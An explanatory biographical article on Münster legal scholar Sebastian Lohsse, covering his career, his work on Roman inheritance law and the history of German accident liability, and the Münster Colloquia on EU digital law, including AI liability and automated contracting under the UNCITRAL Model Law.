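# Sebastian Lohsse: career and work in Roman law, European private law and AI liability

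## Education, career and the chair at Münster

Sebastian Lohsse is a German legal scholar who has held a chair at the University of Münster since July 2012. He works mainly on Roman law, particularly inheritance, and also on modern private law, which governs contract, property, inheritance and compensation for harm between private persons and firms. People who follow AI policy are most likely to come across him as an editor of a series of conference volumes on EU law and the digital economy, two of which deal with liability for artificial intelligence. He edits the series with Reiner Schulze, a Münster professor of German and European civil law, and Dirk Staudenmayer, a contract-law specialist from the European Commission.

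Roman law is relevant to AI liability. If a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian, the pedestrian has no contract with whoever built the robot or sent it out, so any duty to compensate the pedestrian falls under non-contractual liability, which English-speaking lawyers call tort law. Some of the concepts in this field go back to the Roman jurists, others to the period when railways and then cars began to injure people in large numbers. Much of the argument about AI is over which of these concepts to extend. Lohsse came to the question through its history. He published a study of German liability for road accidents in 2010, nine years before the first AI volume.

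Fault liability requires the defendant to have acted intentionally or carelessly. Strict liability requires no fault and usually falls on someone who operates something especially dangerous, such as a railway or a car. Product liability makes a producer pay for harm caused by a defective product. One road accident can involve all three. A driver who hits a cyclist while looking at a phone is liable for fault. Under German law, the keeper of the car owes the cyclist compensation even if the driver did nothing wrong. If the brakes failed because of a manufacturing defect, the cyclist can also claim against the manufacturer.

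### Bonn, Edinburgh and Nanjing

Lohsse studied law in Bonn and Edinburgh from 1995 to 2000, according to the University of Münster's *Vita*, his official CV. In Edinburgh in 1998 he won the Thow Scholarship in Property Law and two awards in civil law, the Muirhead Prize and the Forensic Essay Prize. "Civil law" at a Scottish university means Roman law and the tradition that grew out of it. He also won the Steedman Ramage WS Prize in European Community law there, according to *Prof. Dr. Sebastian Lohsse*, his profile page at one of the University of Münster's research clusters. In 1999 he took first place at the European Law Moot Court in Luxembourg, a competition in which students plead an invented case, and also won the award for best speaker.

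German lawyers sit two state examinations, one after university and one after a practical traineeship, and only the second qualifies them as judges or attorneys. Lohsse passed the first in Cologne in 2000 and the second in Düsseldorf in 2005, after a traineeship at the Cologne regional court. He stayed in academia between the two. The University of Münster's research portal entry, *Prof. Dr. Sebastian Lohsse*, lists him at Bonn's institute for Roman law from 1998, when he was still a student assistant. From 2000 he was a research assistant there under Rolf Knütel, the Roman law scholar who most shaped his career. Lohsse later took over a student textbook of Roman private law that Knütel had kept up to date for several editions, and in 2021 he and three colleagues published a 1,499-page volume of Knütel's selected writings.

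Lohsse received his doctorate from Bonn in 2006 with a thesis on accrual, the Roman rule that if one beneficiary of a will cannot or does not take a share, it passes to the co-beneficiary. The University of Bonn, together with the Italian ambassador, awarded the thesis the President of the Italian Republic's prize for the best academic work in the law faculty in 2006/07. In 2010, the law faculty of the University of Naples awarded it a prize in an international competition for works on Roman law.

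He then spent a year in China as deputy director of the German-Chinese law institute in Nanjing. China adopted a new property statute in 2007, and Lohsse translated it into German with three colleagues, according to his list of publications (University of Münster, *Schriftenverzeichnis*, 2022). He also edited a German journal of Chinese law that year. He returned to Nanjing as a guest professor in 2010 and has advised a Beijing project that translates German legal literature. His research interests include the spread of continental European civil law to East Asia.

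### The habilitation and the call to Münster

In 2007 Lohsse returned to the Bonn institute as an *Akademischer Rat*, an academic civil servant below the rank of professor, now under Martin Schermaier. Two years later the North Rhine-Westphalian Academy of Sciences, Humanities and the Arts admitted him to its college for young researchers. During these years he worked mainly on his habilitation, the German post-doctoral qualification, which requires a second major work, normally on a subject far from that of the doctoral thesis. If the faculty accepts the work, the scholar receives a licence to teach certain named subjects as a professor. These subjects indicate which chairs the holder can credibly apply for.

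Lohsse completed his habilitation in 2011, and Bonn licensed him to teach civil law, Roman law, the modern history of private law and European private law. His thesis, *Aequitas Martiniana*, examines how the early glossators, the jurists who revived the study of Roman law in medieval Bologna and wrote notes in the margins of its texts, dealt with their ancient sources. The title points to Martinus, a twelfth-century glossator known for preferring *aequitas* (fairness or equity) to the strict letter of the text. According to its subtitle, the thesis also contributes to the foundations of modern unjust enrichment (the duty to give back a gain to which one has no right) and *Zufallshaftung* (liability for chance events for which nobody is to blame). Strict liability tries to solve a similar problem, so it would be useful to know how Lohsse treats *Zufallshaftung*. But in January 2022, more than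 ten years after he submitted the 317-page manuscript, he still listed it as in preparation for publication. A 2021 article on how the glossators related *aequitas* to law covers a related subject.

A German chair (*Lehrstuhl*) is a full professorship for a fixed set of subjects, usually permanent and with its own staff. To fill one, a university chooses among applicants and issues a "call", which the candidate may turn down. Lohsse was a substitute professor at Münster in the winter of 2011/12, and in February and March 2012 he received three calls. Göttingen's was for Roman law, civil law and the modern history of private law, and Passau's was for civil law and Roman law. Münster's was for German and European private law plus an unspecified *Grundlagenfach*, a "foundation subject" such as legal history or legal philosophy. He spent the summer term substituting in both Göttingen and Münster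 and took up the Münster chair in July.

The chair's full title is now Roman Law and Comparative Legal History, Civil Law and European Private Law. Some of the university's English pages have "History of Comparative Law", which would be a different subject. He appears to still hold the chair. The notes on the editors in Jansen and Lohsse (2025), *125 Jahre Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, a collection on the German Civil Code, give it as his post in June 2025, and the faculty's website still listed him in mid-2026.

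### Why one professor teaches Roman and modern law

Chairs that combine legal history with civil or private law are ordinary in Germany. The University of Münster's *Institute of Labour, Social and Business Law*, a page that covers chairs across private law, lists four professors at the Institute for Legal History: Nils Jansen, Peter Oestmann, Elsemieke Daalder and Lohsse. All four have civil or private law in their chair's title as well as history. Younger scholars qualify in the same way. David Kästle-Lamparter completed his habilitation at Münster in 2025, and his CV, the University of Mannheim's *PD Dr. David Kästle-Lamparter* (2026), lists a teaching licence for civil law, Roman law, European legal history, comparative law and European private law.

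German private law descends partly from Roman law. In the sixth century the emperor Justinian had the law of the Roman Empire collected, and the most important part of the collection, the Digest, consists of extracts from the classical Roman jurists. Scholars in northern Italy rediscovered the Digest in the eleventh century. Over the following centuries universities taught it and courts used it across much of the continent as a *ius commune*, or common law of Europe. The drafters of the modern civil codes, including the German Civil Code, in force since 1900, built on that tradition. Lohsse's lecture course on the Roman law of obligations, as he describes it in the University of Münster's *Das Studium der Rechtsgeschichte*, therefore covers topics that any German law student knows from current law: how parties conclude a contract, what happens if one of them was mistaken, the seller's liability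 for defective goods, unjust enrichment, and liability for wrongs.

Münster's law students must take two courses on the foundations of law, at least one of them historical, according to *Rechtsgeschichte Studieren*, an older study guide by Holfeld, Jansen and colleagues to which Lohsse contributed. The faculty therefore needs legal historians every year. But it needs many more hours of teaching in current law, so a professor who can teach both is easier to justify than one who can teach only Roman law.

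In an introduction he wrote for the Münster guide, Lohsse argues that law is more than the rules now in force, and that students who look only at those may come to see them as static. Studying history shows them how and why people changed a rule or its interpretation, and what arguments they used. He thinks this helps students understand current law, criticise it and prepare for what comes next. The text is meant to attract students to his courses, so it should not be read as a full theory. He teaches this way of studying law most directly in his Digest exegesis class, where he and his students work through a passage by a Roman jurist and argue about the legal problem in it. He provides translations, so students don't need Latin.

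### European private law and the Münster centre

"European private law", the last item in the chair's title, has two meanings. It can mean the private-law rules that the EU makes, or the scholarly search for what the private laws of European countries have in common, by comparing them or by tracing them back to shared sources. Scholars of Roman law have an obvious role in the second, and many of those who work on it have also worked on the first.

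For a time a single European civil code seemed likely. The European Parliament called for one in 1989 and again in 1994. In 1998 the German jurist Christian von Bar started a group of academics to work on a text, according to the encyclopedia article *Study Group on a European Civil Code* (Max-EuP 2012). The group saw itself as the successor to an earlier commission that had drafted the Principles of European Contract Law, a set of non-binding model rules. The group's work did not lead to a code. Lohsse wrote the notes on nearly all of the Principles' chapter on validity for a large Oxford commentary of 2018. The chapter deals with contracts entered into by mistake or under the influence of fraud or threats.

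The EU has gone on legislating topic by topic instead, very often through directives, which member states must carry over into their national law by a set date. It harmonised product liability this way in 1985, and some of the rules on contracts for digital content and smart products in 2019. This method leaves national codes in place but adds new material to them, and German scholars have not always welcomed it. Jansen and Lohsse describe an irony here. For most of the twentieth century, German private lawyers criticised their own Civil Code as rigid and individualistic. After 2000, many began to defend those same features, such as the freedom of private parties to arrange their own affairs, against consumer protection rules and European projects of unification. By then, the two editors write, courts and legislators had changed the code so much that its original structure was hard to make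 out. They leave open how far the older way of thinking can cope with present problems.

Münster's civil law chairs set up the Centre for European Private Law as a joint research unit on 5 December 1997. It built up a library and ran seminars, lectures and symposia. Its work is aimed at judges, practising lawyers and civil servants as well as academics and students. In its early years it also offered EU-sponsored fellowships to doctoral students from outside Germany. According to the EU's research database CORDIS, their theme was the harmonisation of business and consumer law: how member states implement directives, how domestic law changes as a result, and how this affects markets. Schulze was executive director from the start until 2012, according to Academia Europaea's *Reiner Schulze*, and Lohsse succeeded him that November. The centre's homepage, the University of Münster's *Centrum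 für Europäisches Privatrecht*, advertises a book on AI liability and another on smart products.

It is doubtful whether the University of Münster's *Centre for European Private Law* still operates. The university's research portal marks it as "ended", but the centre's homepage is still online and Lohsse's university profile still names him as executive director. The newest book on the homepage discusses legislative proposals of September 2022, which suggests that nobody has updated the page for some time. Lohsse became director in 2012, but the post may since have lapsed.

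Since July 2013 Lohsse has also been a fellow of the European Law Institute, an independent body that studies European law and drafts proposals for improving it. Fellows are its individual members, so the title alone does not show that he worked on any of its proposals.

### The "Religion and Politics" cluster

Lohsse's other large commitment at Münster was a project on how people have used *aequitas*, or fairness, since the Middle Ages, a return to the subject of his habilitation. He led it from November 2014 within the Cluster of Excellence "Religion and Politics". This research network, which the German Research Foundation finances after a national competition, dates from 2007 and brings together about 150 researchers from 20 disciplines. Jurists, theologians and philosophers have appealed to fairness to justify decisions that the written rules did not clearly support. The University of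 Münster's *AEQUITAS AS A TOPOS OF LEGITIMATION BETWEEN RELIGION, LAW AND POLITICS* sets out the question of which outside values entered the law this way and who was entitled to bring them in. A separate part of the project covered the years around 1100 and examined how the ancient Roman texts had acquired their authority over medieval jurists, and whether they had it from the beginning.

Lohsse directed a second project with almost the same description, the University of Münster's *Contract law between legistics and canonistics*, from January 2019 to December 2025, when his funded work in the cluster ended. According to the University of Münster's *No new funding phase for the Cluster of Excellence “Religion and Politics”* (2025), the German Research Foundation declined in May 2025 to fund the cluster for another period. The cluster will wind down by 2027. From April to September 2024,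 Lohsse was a University of Münster fellow at a research college on legal unity and pluralism, one of the projects that grew out of the cluster.

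## Roman law and the history of accident liability

### Accrual in the Roman law of legacies

Lohsse's *Ius adcrescendi* (2008), his published doctoral thesis, deals with accrual between people who were left the same legacy. A legacy is a gift of a particular thing from an estate, whereas the heir takes the estate as a whole. The thesis starts from two passages in Gaius's *Institutes*, a second-century textbook.

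Gaius describes four forms of legacy, two of which matter here. In a legacy by vindication, the testator used the words "I give and bequeath", and the legatee became the owner as soon as the heir accepted the estate. The form is named after the action with which owners recover their property. In a legacy by condemnation, the words were "let my heir be condemned to give". Ownership stayed with the heir, and the legatee had only a claim against him.

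Suppose a testator leaves a field worth 100 jointly to Titius and Seius, and Seius dies before the testator. If the legacy was by vindication, Seius's half accrues to Titius, who gets the whole field. If it was by condemnation, Titius gets half and the heir keeps the rest. Had Seius lived, the two men would have had 50 each in both cases. Separate bequests ("the field to Titius", then "the same field to Seius") add a further variation:

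| Form of legacy | Both legatees live | Seius dies first |
|---|---|---|
| Vindication, joint or separate | 50 each | Titius gets 100 |
| Condemnation, joint | 50 each | Titius gets 50, the heir keeps 50 |
| Condemnation, separate | One gets the field, the other its value of 100 | Titius gets the field, the heir pays nothing more |

In *Die coniunctio in testamentarischen Verfügungen des klassischen römischen Rechts* (2014), a later study of joint legacies that draws on Lohsse's translations, Lösch explains the difference by what each legatee has. Under a legacy by vindication, each has a right to the whole field and must share it only because the other has the same right. When one drops out, the other no longer has to share. Under a legacy by condemnation, the heir has one fewer debt when a legatee drops out, but no part of the field becomes free, so Lösch calls accrual logically impossible.

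That seems too strong. When the testator names the legatees separately, the heir does owe each of them the whole field. The jurists chose to give each joint legatee a claim to half, but they could have given each a claim to the whole and reduced it only if both men claimed.

Lohsse also considers it inadequate to say that the survivor's share is simply not reduced. He treats accrual between legatees who already own the thing together as a case of accrual between co-owners, and then extends this result to the period before they become owners. Lösch (2012) also concludes that the legal basis is co-ownership in fractional shares. Many scholars had instead pointed to the *consortium*, an early Roman community of heirs who held an estate undivided.

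By Gaius's time the example would often have had a different result. The *lex Papia*, a statute of the emperor Augustus, gave lapsed shares to people named in the will who had children. If Titius had children, he took Seius's half ahead of the heir, and most jurists thought the form of the legacy made no difference. Lohsse therefore has to work out where the older rules still applied, and he examines cases such as soldiers' wills, legacies that were void from the start, and legatees who dropped out after the will was opened.

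Much of the difficulty comes from the wording of the will. Gaius allows accrual under a legacy by vindication whether the testator names the legatees jointly or separately, but other Roman texts seem to require a joint legacy. Lösch attributes the difference to change over time. In the first century Sabinus required a single sentence that joined the names with "and". Javolenus and Julian later thought it enough that the testator had left both people the same thing. If the testator writes "to Titius and Seius in equal shares", however, he has already divided the field, and the legatees are joined only in the wording. Lohsse finds no accrual in that case, so Titius can lose 50 because the testator added "in equal shares".

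Lohsse spends about seventeen pages on one short text by Javolenus. A testator leaves half a field to Maevius, the other half to Seius and the whole of the same field to Titius. Seius dies, and Javolenus divides his share between Maevius and Titius in proportion to their legacies. One would expect Titius to take it all, since the testator left Maevius no part of that half. Lohsse argues that the decision is compatible with the ordinary rules, whereas scholars since the glossators have treated it as an exception or looked for an indirect link between Maevius and Seius through Titius.

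A large part of the thesis concerns usufruct, the right to use another person's property and take its fruits, usually for life. If Titius and Seius own a field together and Seius dies, his half goes to his heirs. But if they have only a usufruct, Titius gets the use of the whole field, even if Seius dies years after they acquired their rights. The traditional explanation was that a usufruct arises anew every day. Lohsse rejects this and attributes the difference to the later date at which a legacy of usufruct vests.

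Accrual could also determine who could sue for a wrong. In a Digest case that Lohsse discusses, a testator leaves the slave Stichus to Titius and Seius. Titius accepts, but someone kills Stichus before Seius decides, and Seius then declines the legacy. Titius can sue the killer as if he had been the only legatee, because Seius's share of the ownership accrues to Titius retroactively. He sues under the *lex Aquilia*, the Roman statute on wrongful damage, which German courts still applied when the railways arrived.

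### Railways and cars

Lohsse wrote the chapter on Germany in Ernst's *The Development of Traffic Liability* (2010), which compares how six legal systems dealt with personal injuries from railway and car accidents. In his *General introduction*, Ernst describes two difficulties that railways created for the older law. Liability depended on fault, but some accidents were unavoidable with the technology of the time. And even if a railway worker had been careless, he was unlikely to have the money to compensate the victims, and in some countries his employer was liable only for carelessness in choosing or supervising him.

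Prussia legislated on railway liability in 1838, when its only railway was a 34-kilometre line between Berlin and Potsdam. The liability clause, translated in Brüggemeier's *Risk and Strict Liability* (2012), made the railway company liable for damage to the people and goods it carried, and to other people and their goods. The company could escape liability only by proving that the victim was at fault or that an unavoidable external event had caused the damage. The dangerous nature of railways did not count as such an event. Passengers injured when a broken axle derailed a train did not have to prove that anyone had been careless.

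The ministry first planned only to presume that the company was at fault. An opinion by Friedrich Carl von Savigny, the leading scholar of Roman law at the time, strongly influenced the final version. According to Brüggemeier, Savigny seems to have had in mind the Roman rule that sea carriers, innkeepers and stable keepers were liable for their customers' goods even without fault, except for acts of God. Savigny also wanted to protect landowners near the line from sparks and vibrations, but the courts read that part of the clause narrowly. They were more generous to railway workers, whom the legislator had thought of mainly as people who might cause accidents.

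Companies could contract out of the Prussian rule, and regularly did so in their passenger terms and employment contracts. A commercial code of 1861 stopped this for transport contracts, and a Prussian statute of 1869 stopped it for workers. Where the Prussian rule did not apply, courts sometimes interpreted fault so broadly that liability hardly depended on it. In 1861 a Munich court held that running a railway was in itself culpable, which made the company liable for a fire that its sparks had started.

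The imperial liability law of 1871 applied throughout the new German Empire. If the operation of a railway killed or injured someone, the company had to pay unless it proved an act of God or the victim's own fault. It could no longer exclude this liability by contract, and the law set no upper limit on compensation. But the railway clause no longer covered damage to property, and Germany had no nationwide rule on such damage until 1940. Until 1900, any contributory fault by the victim defeated the whole claim. After that, courts reduced the compensation in proportion.

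The all-or-nothing defence mattered most for railway workers. Ernst, who refers to Lohsse's chapter for the German figures, reports that they made up 76% of those injured in railway accidents between 1851 and 1879, and that about 90% of the accidents were attributed to their own fault. If so, few of them could have benefited from the new liability. Workers in other dangerous industries had even less protection. Heavy industry blocked a proposal to extend the railway rule to them, so under the 1871 law their employers were liable only if managers or other representatives of the firm were at fault. In 1884 Germany stopped relying on private claims to deal with workplace accidents and introduced compulsory state insurance.

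The motor vehicle law followed in 1909, two years after a first official count had found about 10,000 private cars and 15,000 motorcycles. It made the operator of a car liable if its operation killed or injured someone or damaged property. A driver who was not the operator was liable only for fault, but the law presumed fault. The operator was not liable for an accident caused by an "inevitable event", such as a dog running into the road and making the car swerve into a pedestrian, provided that both he and the driver had taken the greatest possible care. Since 2002, only force majeure, an extraordinary outside event, has relieved the operator of liability, and a dog in the road would be unlikely to qualify.

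The law of 1909 did not protect passengers in the car, and those who rode for free gained protection only in 2002. It also capped compensation to keep insurance affordable. Liability insurance became compulsory in 1939. Ernst thinks insurance has shaped what happens after a road accident today more than the liability rules have. With thousands of accidents to settle, courts and insurers could not argue over fault in each one. In his view, the best argument for strict liability may be that it makes claims easier to settle.

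Brüggemeier and Ernst disagree about how new strict liability was. Brüggemeier regards industrialisation as a turning point for liability law and strict liability as a new element in private law. Ernst replies that the civil law systems had long included liability without fault and that legislators only had to apply it to railways, a response he calls "branching out". Savigny's Roman model for the Prussian act supports Ernst. The car law looks more like a break, since a pedestrian has entrusted nothing to a passing motorist, although it too had a precedent in Roman law, which made people liable to passers-by for things that fell from their buildings. Ernst has the stronger argument about the legal tools, though no Roman rule had to deal with so many injuries.

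In Germany the new rules stayed outside the Civil Code because its drafters refused to burden it with them. The legislature instead passed a separate statute for almost every new technology, including one for aircraft in 1922. The index to Ernst's volume shows that Lohsse's chapter opens with the old view of strict liability as *ius singulare*, an exception to the general principle of fault. The chapter then covers proposals for uniform rules on road, rail and air traffic, and a no-fault insurance scheme that one writer put forward in 1935. Ernst says that nobody seriously tried to enact such grand schemes in the countries he compares. Germany's practice of legislating for each technology separately is part of the background to the later argument about AI.

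### The textbook, the series and the Civil Code

Lohsse took over the student textbook *Römisches Privatrecht* (Roman private law) from Knütel. Max Kaser, one of the best-known scholars of Roman law of the twentieth century, originally wrote it, and Lohsse's edition (2021) is the 22nd. Lösch cites an earlier edition, by Kaser and Knütel, for the theory that accrual among heirs, the subject of Lohsse's thesis, goes back to the ancient *consortium*.

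He and Thomas Finkenauer also edit *Forschungen zum Römischen Recht* (Studies in Roman Law), the series in which his thesis appeared as volume 51. Volume 66, Wimmer's *Quart und Querel* (2025), is again about inheritance, specifically how Roman testators could prevent close relatives from challenging a will that left them too little. Lohsse's University of Münster profile lists two doctoral theses completed under his supervision in 2017, which match the two sides of his own work. One is on a Roman rule about invalid legacies, and the other is on *versari in re illicita*, the doctrine that a person who does something unlawful answers even for its accidental consequences.

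The 2025 volume on the Civil Code came out of a lecture series that Münster's legal historians held in the winter of 2024/25. Several of its essays are about what happens to a code when much of the law develops outside it. Felix Hartmann discusses the example of labour law. As Jansen and Lohsse summarise him, special rules can be seen either as alien to the general law and in need of justification, or as what reshapes it. Hartmann finds that labour law has recently been moving back towards general private law. The same question could be asked about the railway and motor statutes, and Ernst's answer would be that the exceptions gradually came to seem more natural than the old rule.

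Other contributors disagree about how far private law should change. Michael Grünberger and André Reinelt want legal scholars to draw systematically on other disciplines, and use discrimination by algorithms as one example. Jan-Erik Schirmer considers whether nature should have rights. He accepts that courts could handle such claims, but objects that they would make nature an opponent of human beings. Marietta Auer defends private law in its classical form as a necessary part of a liberal society. Jansen and Lohsse do not try to reconcile these positions. They think the future of private law may be more open than ever, and that the main unsettled question is how far society can use it to regulate itself.

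## The Münster Colloquia with Reiner Schulze and Dirk Staudenmayer

Lohsse joined Schulze and Staudenmayer as an organiser of the Münster Colloquia for the second colloquium, in October 2016, and the three have run the series together since then. The programme of the first one, University of Münster's *Digital Revolution* (2015), lists only Schulze and Staudenmayer as organisers, and the two of them edited the volume that followed.

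Schulze, like Lohsse, combines legal history with modern private law. He completed his habilitation in Frankfurt in 1983, taught at Trier, and held his Münster chair from 1994 until March 2017, according to the University of Münster's *Professor Dr. Reiner Schulze*. For nine of those years he was a judge at the Higher Regional Court in Hamm. He is now an emeritus professor. He has been on the council of the European Law Institute since 2011 and on a committee for a proposed European Business Code since 2017.

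Staudenmayer has worked at the European Commission since 1994 and led its contract law unit for more than ten years. In March 2023 he became head of the unit for digital transition and judicial training, also in the Commission's department for justice and consumers. He still held that post in June 2025, according to *Digitalisation of Justice* (2025), the University of Bonn's announcement of a lecture he gave there. He also teaches at Münster as an honorary professor.

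### How a colloquium works

A colloquium runs from one lunchtime to the next. Academics and practising lawyers give short talks in blocks, each followed by a long discussion. On the second day Staudenmayer moderates a panel that includes people the law in question will affect. For 2019 the organisers invited the German justice ministry, the European consumer organisation BEUC, the digital industry association Bitkom and the European bar council. In 2024 the panel included a member of the European Parliament, a UN official and a representative of Porsche. There is usually no conference fee.

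The talks become chapters of a book. In October 2018, for example, Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2018) signed the preface to the volume of contributions from that April's colloquium. The programmes for 2016, 2017, 2019, 2024 and November 2025 list Lohsse only for a welcome or concluding remarks. His views on the series' subjects are therefore easiest to find in the volumes' introductions, which he signs with Schulze and Staudenmayer.

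Staudenmayer's double role is useful to the series but also a reason for caution. The colloquia often deal with a law that the Commission has proposed or is about to propose, and he can explain what the Commission wants and hear objections early. In 2016 the speakers discussed what the Commission should change in a proposal it had published ten months earlier. But an official is not well placed to criticise his own institution in print. *Private Law and the Data Act* (2024), the University of Münster's programme for that year's colloquium, calls the EU's new Data Act "a major milestone", and Staudenmayer used the same word in his opening talk. The joint introductions are best read as well-informed accounts by people close to the legislation, not as Commission positions, and they do not show which of the three editors supplied a given argument.

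University of Münster's *Münster Colloquia on EU Law and the Digital Economy* lists ten colloquia between 2015 and 2025:

| No. | Date | Subject | EU measure at issue | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 October 2015 | 3D printing, the sharing economy, the Internet of Things | Digital Single Market strategy | I (2016) |
| 2 | 27–28 October 2016 | Contracts for digital content | Proposed Digital Content Directive | II (2017) |
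| 3 | 4–5 May 2017 | Trade in data | Commission communication on the data economy | III (2017) |
| 4 | 12–13 April 2018 | Liability for robotics and the Internet of Things | No proposal yet, only discussions at EU level | IV (2019) |
| 5 | 16–17 May 2019 | Personal data as payment | Digital Content Directive | V (2020) |
| 6 | 2021 | Smart products | Product Liability Directive, rules on digital content | VI (2022) |
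| 7 | 2022 | Liability for AI | Liability proposals of September 2022 | VII (2023) |
| 8 | 11–12 January 2024 | Private law and the Data Act | Data Act | VIII (2024) |
| 9 | 9–10 January 2025 | Contracts made by or with AI | None; the UN Model Law on Automated Contracting | IX (2026) |
| 10 | 27–28 November 2025 | Model contract clauses | Draft model terms under the Data Act | X (announced for August 2026) |

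Booksellers announced the tenth volume, *Model Contract Clauses under the Data Act*, for about 31 August 2026. The series homepage lists no eleventh colloquium, but it is an unreliable guide to the organisers' plans because in July 2026 it still listed the November 2025 colloquium as "upcoming".

Contract law and liability often overlap in the series. A smart product, such as a heating system controlled by an app, is a physical object that depends on software, so an update can change it long after the sale. According to the University of Münster's announcement, the organisers asked in 2021 about the right to modify digital content and services after the contract, and how the Product Liability Directive could deal with smart products. The first question concerns what the buyer can demand under the contract, and the second concerns who pays if the product injures someone.

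The *European Review of Private Law* carried an item on the 2016 colloquium, *Contracts for the Supply of Digital Content*, in its 25th volume.

### Paying with personal data

Many apps cost no money, and their providers earn their income from what they learn about the users. The Digital Content Directive of 2019 applies to contracts under which a trader supplies digital content or a digital service and the consumer gives the trader access to personal data. Users of free services can therefore have contractual rights when the service is defective, even though they paid no money.

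This is hard to fit into contract law, because contracts are binding, whereas data protection law lets people withdraw their consent. Suppose Anna signs up for a fitness app for a year and lets the provider use her training data for advertising. After a month she withdraws her consent. If she owed damages for doing so, she would not really be free to withdraw. But if her withdrawal had no effect on the contract, the provider would have to supply the app for another eleven months for nothing in return.

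The 2019 colloquium dealt largely with cases of this kind. According to the University of Münster's programme, *Data as Counter-Performance* (2019), Martin Schmidt-Kessel of Bayreuth spoke on how the contract could remain binding despite the right to withdraw consent, and Juliette Sénéchal of Lille on how using that right affects the consumer's other rights and duties. Sergio Cámara Lapuente of La Rioja discussed what happens to the data when the contract ends. Unlike refunding a price, returning data is of little use if the trader keeps a copy, so the consumer needs a right to have the data erased.

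Remedies cause a similar difficulty. If an app that costs 50 euros lacks half its promised functions, a court can reduce the price, but it cannot sensibly order the provider to give back half of Anna's training data. The organisers thought both EU and national legislators had the task of fitting the new idea into the existing rules on performance and remedies.

Some scholars doubt that people should be able to trade personal data at all. Václav Janeček of Oxford called his talk "Data Extra Commercium", after the Roman category of things outside commerce, such as temples, which nobody could validly buy or sell. If personal data belonged in that category, people would probably still make these contracts, and users would have fewer rights under them. Using the Directive to protect people who already trade their data does not require approving of the practice.

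### From trade in data to the Data Act

The 2017 colloquium was about what legal form companies' trade in data should take. The programme, University of Münster's *Trading Data in the Digital Economy* (2017), groups the talks under exclusive rights, compulsory licences and contracts. An exclusive right, something like ownership, would let the holder keep everyone else from using the data, while a compulsory licence would force the holder to let others use them. Bernt Hugenholtz of Amsterdam asked whether data property would be a "welcome guest or misfit" in intellectual property law.

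The Data Act, a 2023 regulation, gives users a right of access to data and relies on contracts for the details. A modern tractor, for example, records how its engine runs and where it has worked, and the manufacturer often controls these data. The farmer can demand access and can also have the data sent to an independent repair shop. Under the Act, the manufacturer is the data holder, the farmer the user and the repair shop the data recipient, and each pair may need a contract.

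A manufacturer can make a right of access useless through the terms it attaches. The European Commission (2025) warns that unfair terms can make accessing data or changing cloud provider too expensive to be worthwhile. The Act therefore subjects certain terms to a fairness test when one business imposes them on another. It also requires the Commission to produce model terms that businesses can choose to use.

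The colloquium of January 2024 had already discussed the model terms. Christiane Wendehorst of Vienna spoke on drafting them for when the Act requires a company to share data, and Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell of Madrid for when companies share data voluntarily. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, an expert group then prepared terms for four kinds of contract. The Commission's text is dated 24 November 2025, three days before the tenth colloquium opened. *EU Data Act* (2025), by the law firm BCLP, describes it as a draft recommendation aimed particularly at small and medium-sized companies.

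A large manufacturer has no obvious reason to choose balanced terms if its own are more favourable to it. The University of Münster's *Model Contract Clauses under the Data Act* (2025), the programme for the tenth colloquium, gives one possible reason, which is that the clauses also show businesses how the legislator expected the Act to work in practice. If courts use them in this way when they apply the fairness test, the clauses could affect contracts that do not include them. Otherwise, they will mainly help companies that already wanted a fair contract and would have had to pay a lawyer to draft it.

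National law is a further obstacle. Friedrich Graf von Westphalen, a German attorney, spoke in Münster on whether some of the model terms would be valid under Germany's rules on standard terms, which also protect businesses. A non-binding EU recommendation cannot override those rules, so a German court could in theory find a clause invalid even if a company had copied it from the official text.

The Commission drafted separate standard clauses for cloud services, covering matters such as moving to another provider. Companies can add them to an existing contract individually or as a set, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *standard contractual clauses (SCCs)*. Andreas Sattler of Munich asked at the colloquium whether the Act's rules really make switching possible. Staudenmayer opened the event with a talk on model clauses as a legislative tool, though he had left the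 contract law unit more than two years before.

### Whom a refrigerator's order binds

The ninth colloquium concerned contracts that software concludes without a person looking at them. The volume, *AI-Contracting* (2026), uses a refrigerator as one example. The series had touched on the subject before, for instance in a 2016 talk by Marco Loos of Amsterdam on machine-to-machine contracting. Since then AI systems have made it more pressing, because users often cannot predict what the systems will do.

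Suppose a refrigerator orders milk from an online supermarket whenever the milk runs low, normally two litres a week. One night, while its owner is asleep, it orders 200 litres, and the supermarket's computer accepts. The owner never wanted that much, but the supermarket received an order in the usual form.

Much of the volume deals with the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024. A model law is a template and has no legal force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide that explains each article. The Model Law applies to the milk in three steps.

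The first concerns validity. Under article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed the order. The owner therefore cannot escape the contract on the ground that only two machines were involved.

The next step is to decide whose order it was. Under Article 7, this depends first on any procedure the parties have agreed on, for example in the supermarket's terms. Without one, the order is attributed to the person who uses the system to place orders. The guide mentions several factors that can help identify this person, including who put the system into use, who controls its settings and who benefits, all of which point to the owner. The company that runs the refrigerator's software might be called its operator, but that alone does not make the order the company's. The order cannot be attributed to the refrigerator itself, because the Model Law treats automated systems as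 tools without a will or legal personality. The fact that the order was unexpected does not affect attribution.

Only article 8 helps the owner. It prevents the supermarket from relying on the order if the owner could not reasonably have expected it and the supermarket knew, or should have known, that the owner did not expect it. After a year of orders for two litres, the supermarket should have noticed that an order for 200 was wrong, so the owner probably does not have to pay. If the refrigerator had ordered four litres, the supermarket would have had no reason to suspect a mistake, and the owner would have to pay. The owner might also have to pay for 200 litres if the seller was a wholesaler who had never dealt with this refrigerator and often received orders of that size.

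The second condition is hard to apply when the seller also uses software, because nobody at the supermarket was aware of the order at two in the morning. The drafters considered a rule for establishing the state of mind of someone who acts through a machine. One suggestion was to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which its user put it into operation. They ultimately left the matter to the courts. Article 8 reduces this difficulty by also covering what the supermarket should have known. Otherwise, a seller could improve its legal position by not checking for absurd orders.

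Countries can adopt the Model Law without Article 8. Some of those involved in the drafting thought that the existing law on mistake was enough and that a special rule might interfere with it. The article also departs from UNCITRAL's usual principle that the same law should apply whether people contract on paper or by computer. Where a country adopts the article, the parties can still agree otherwise, so a supermarket could try to put the whole risk on its customers. Consumer protection law, which takes precedence over the Model Law, may prevent this.

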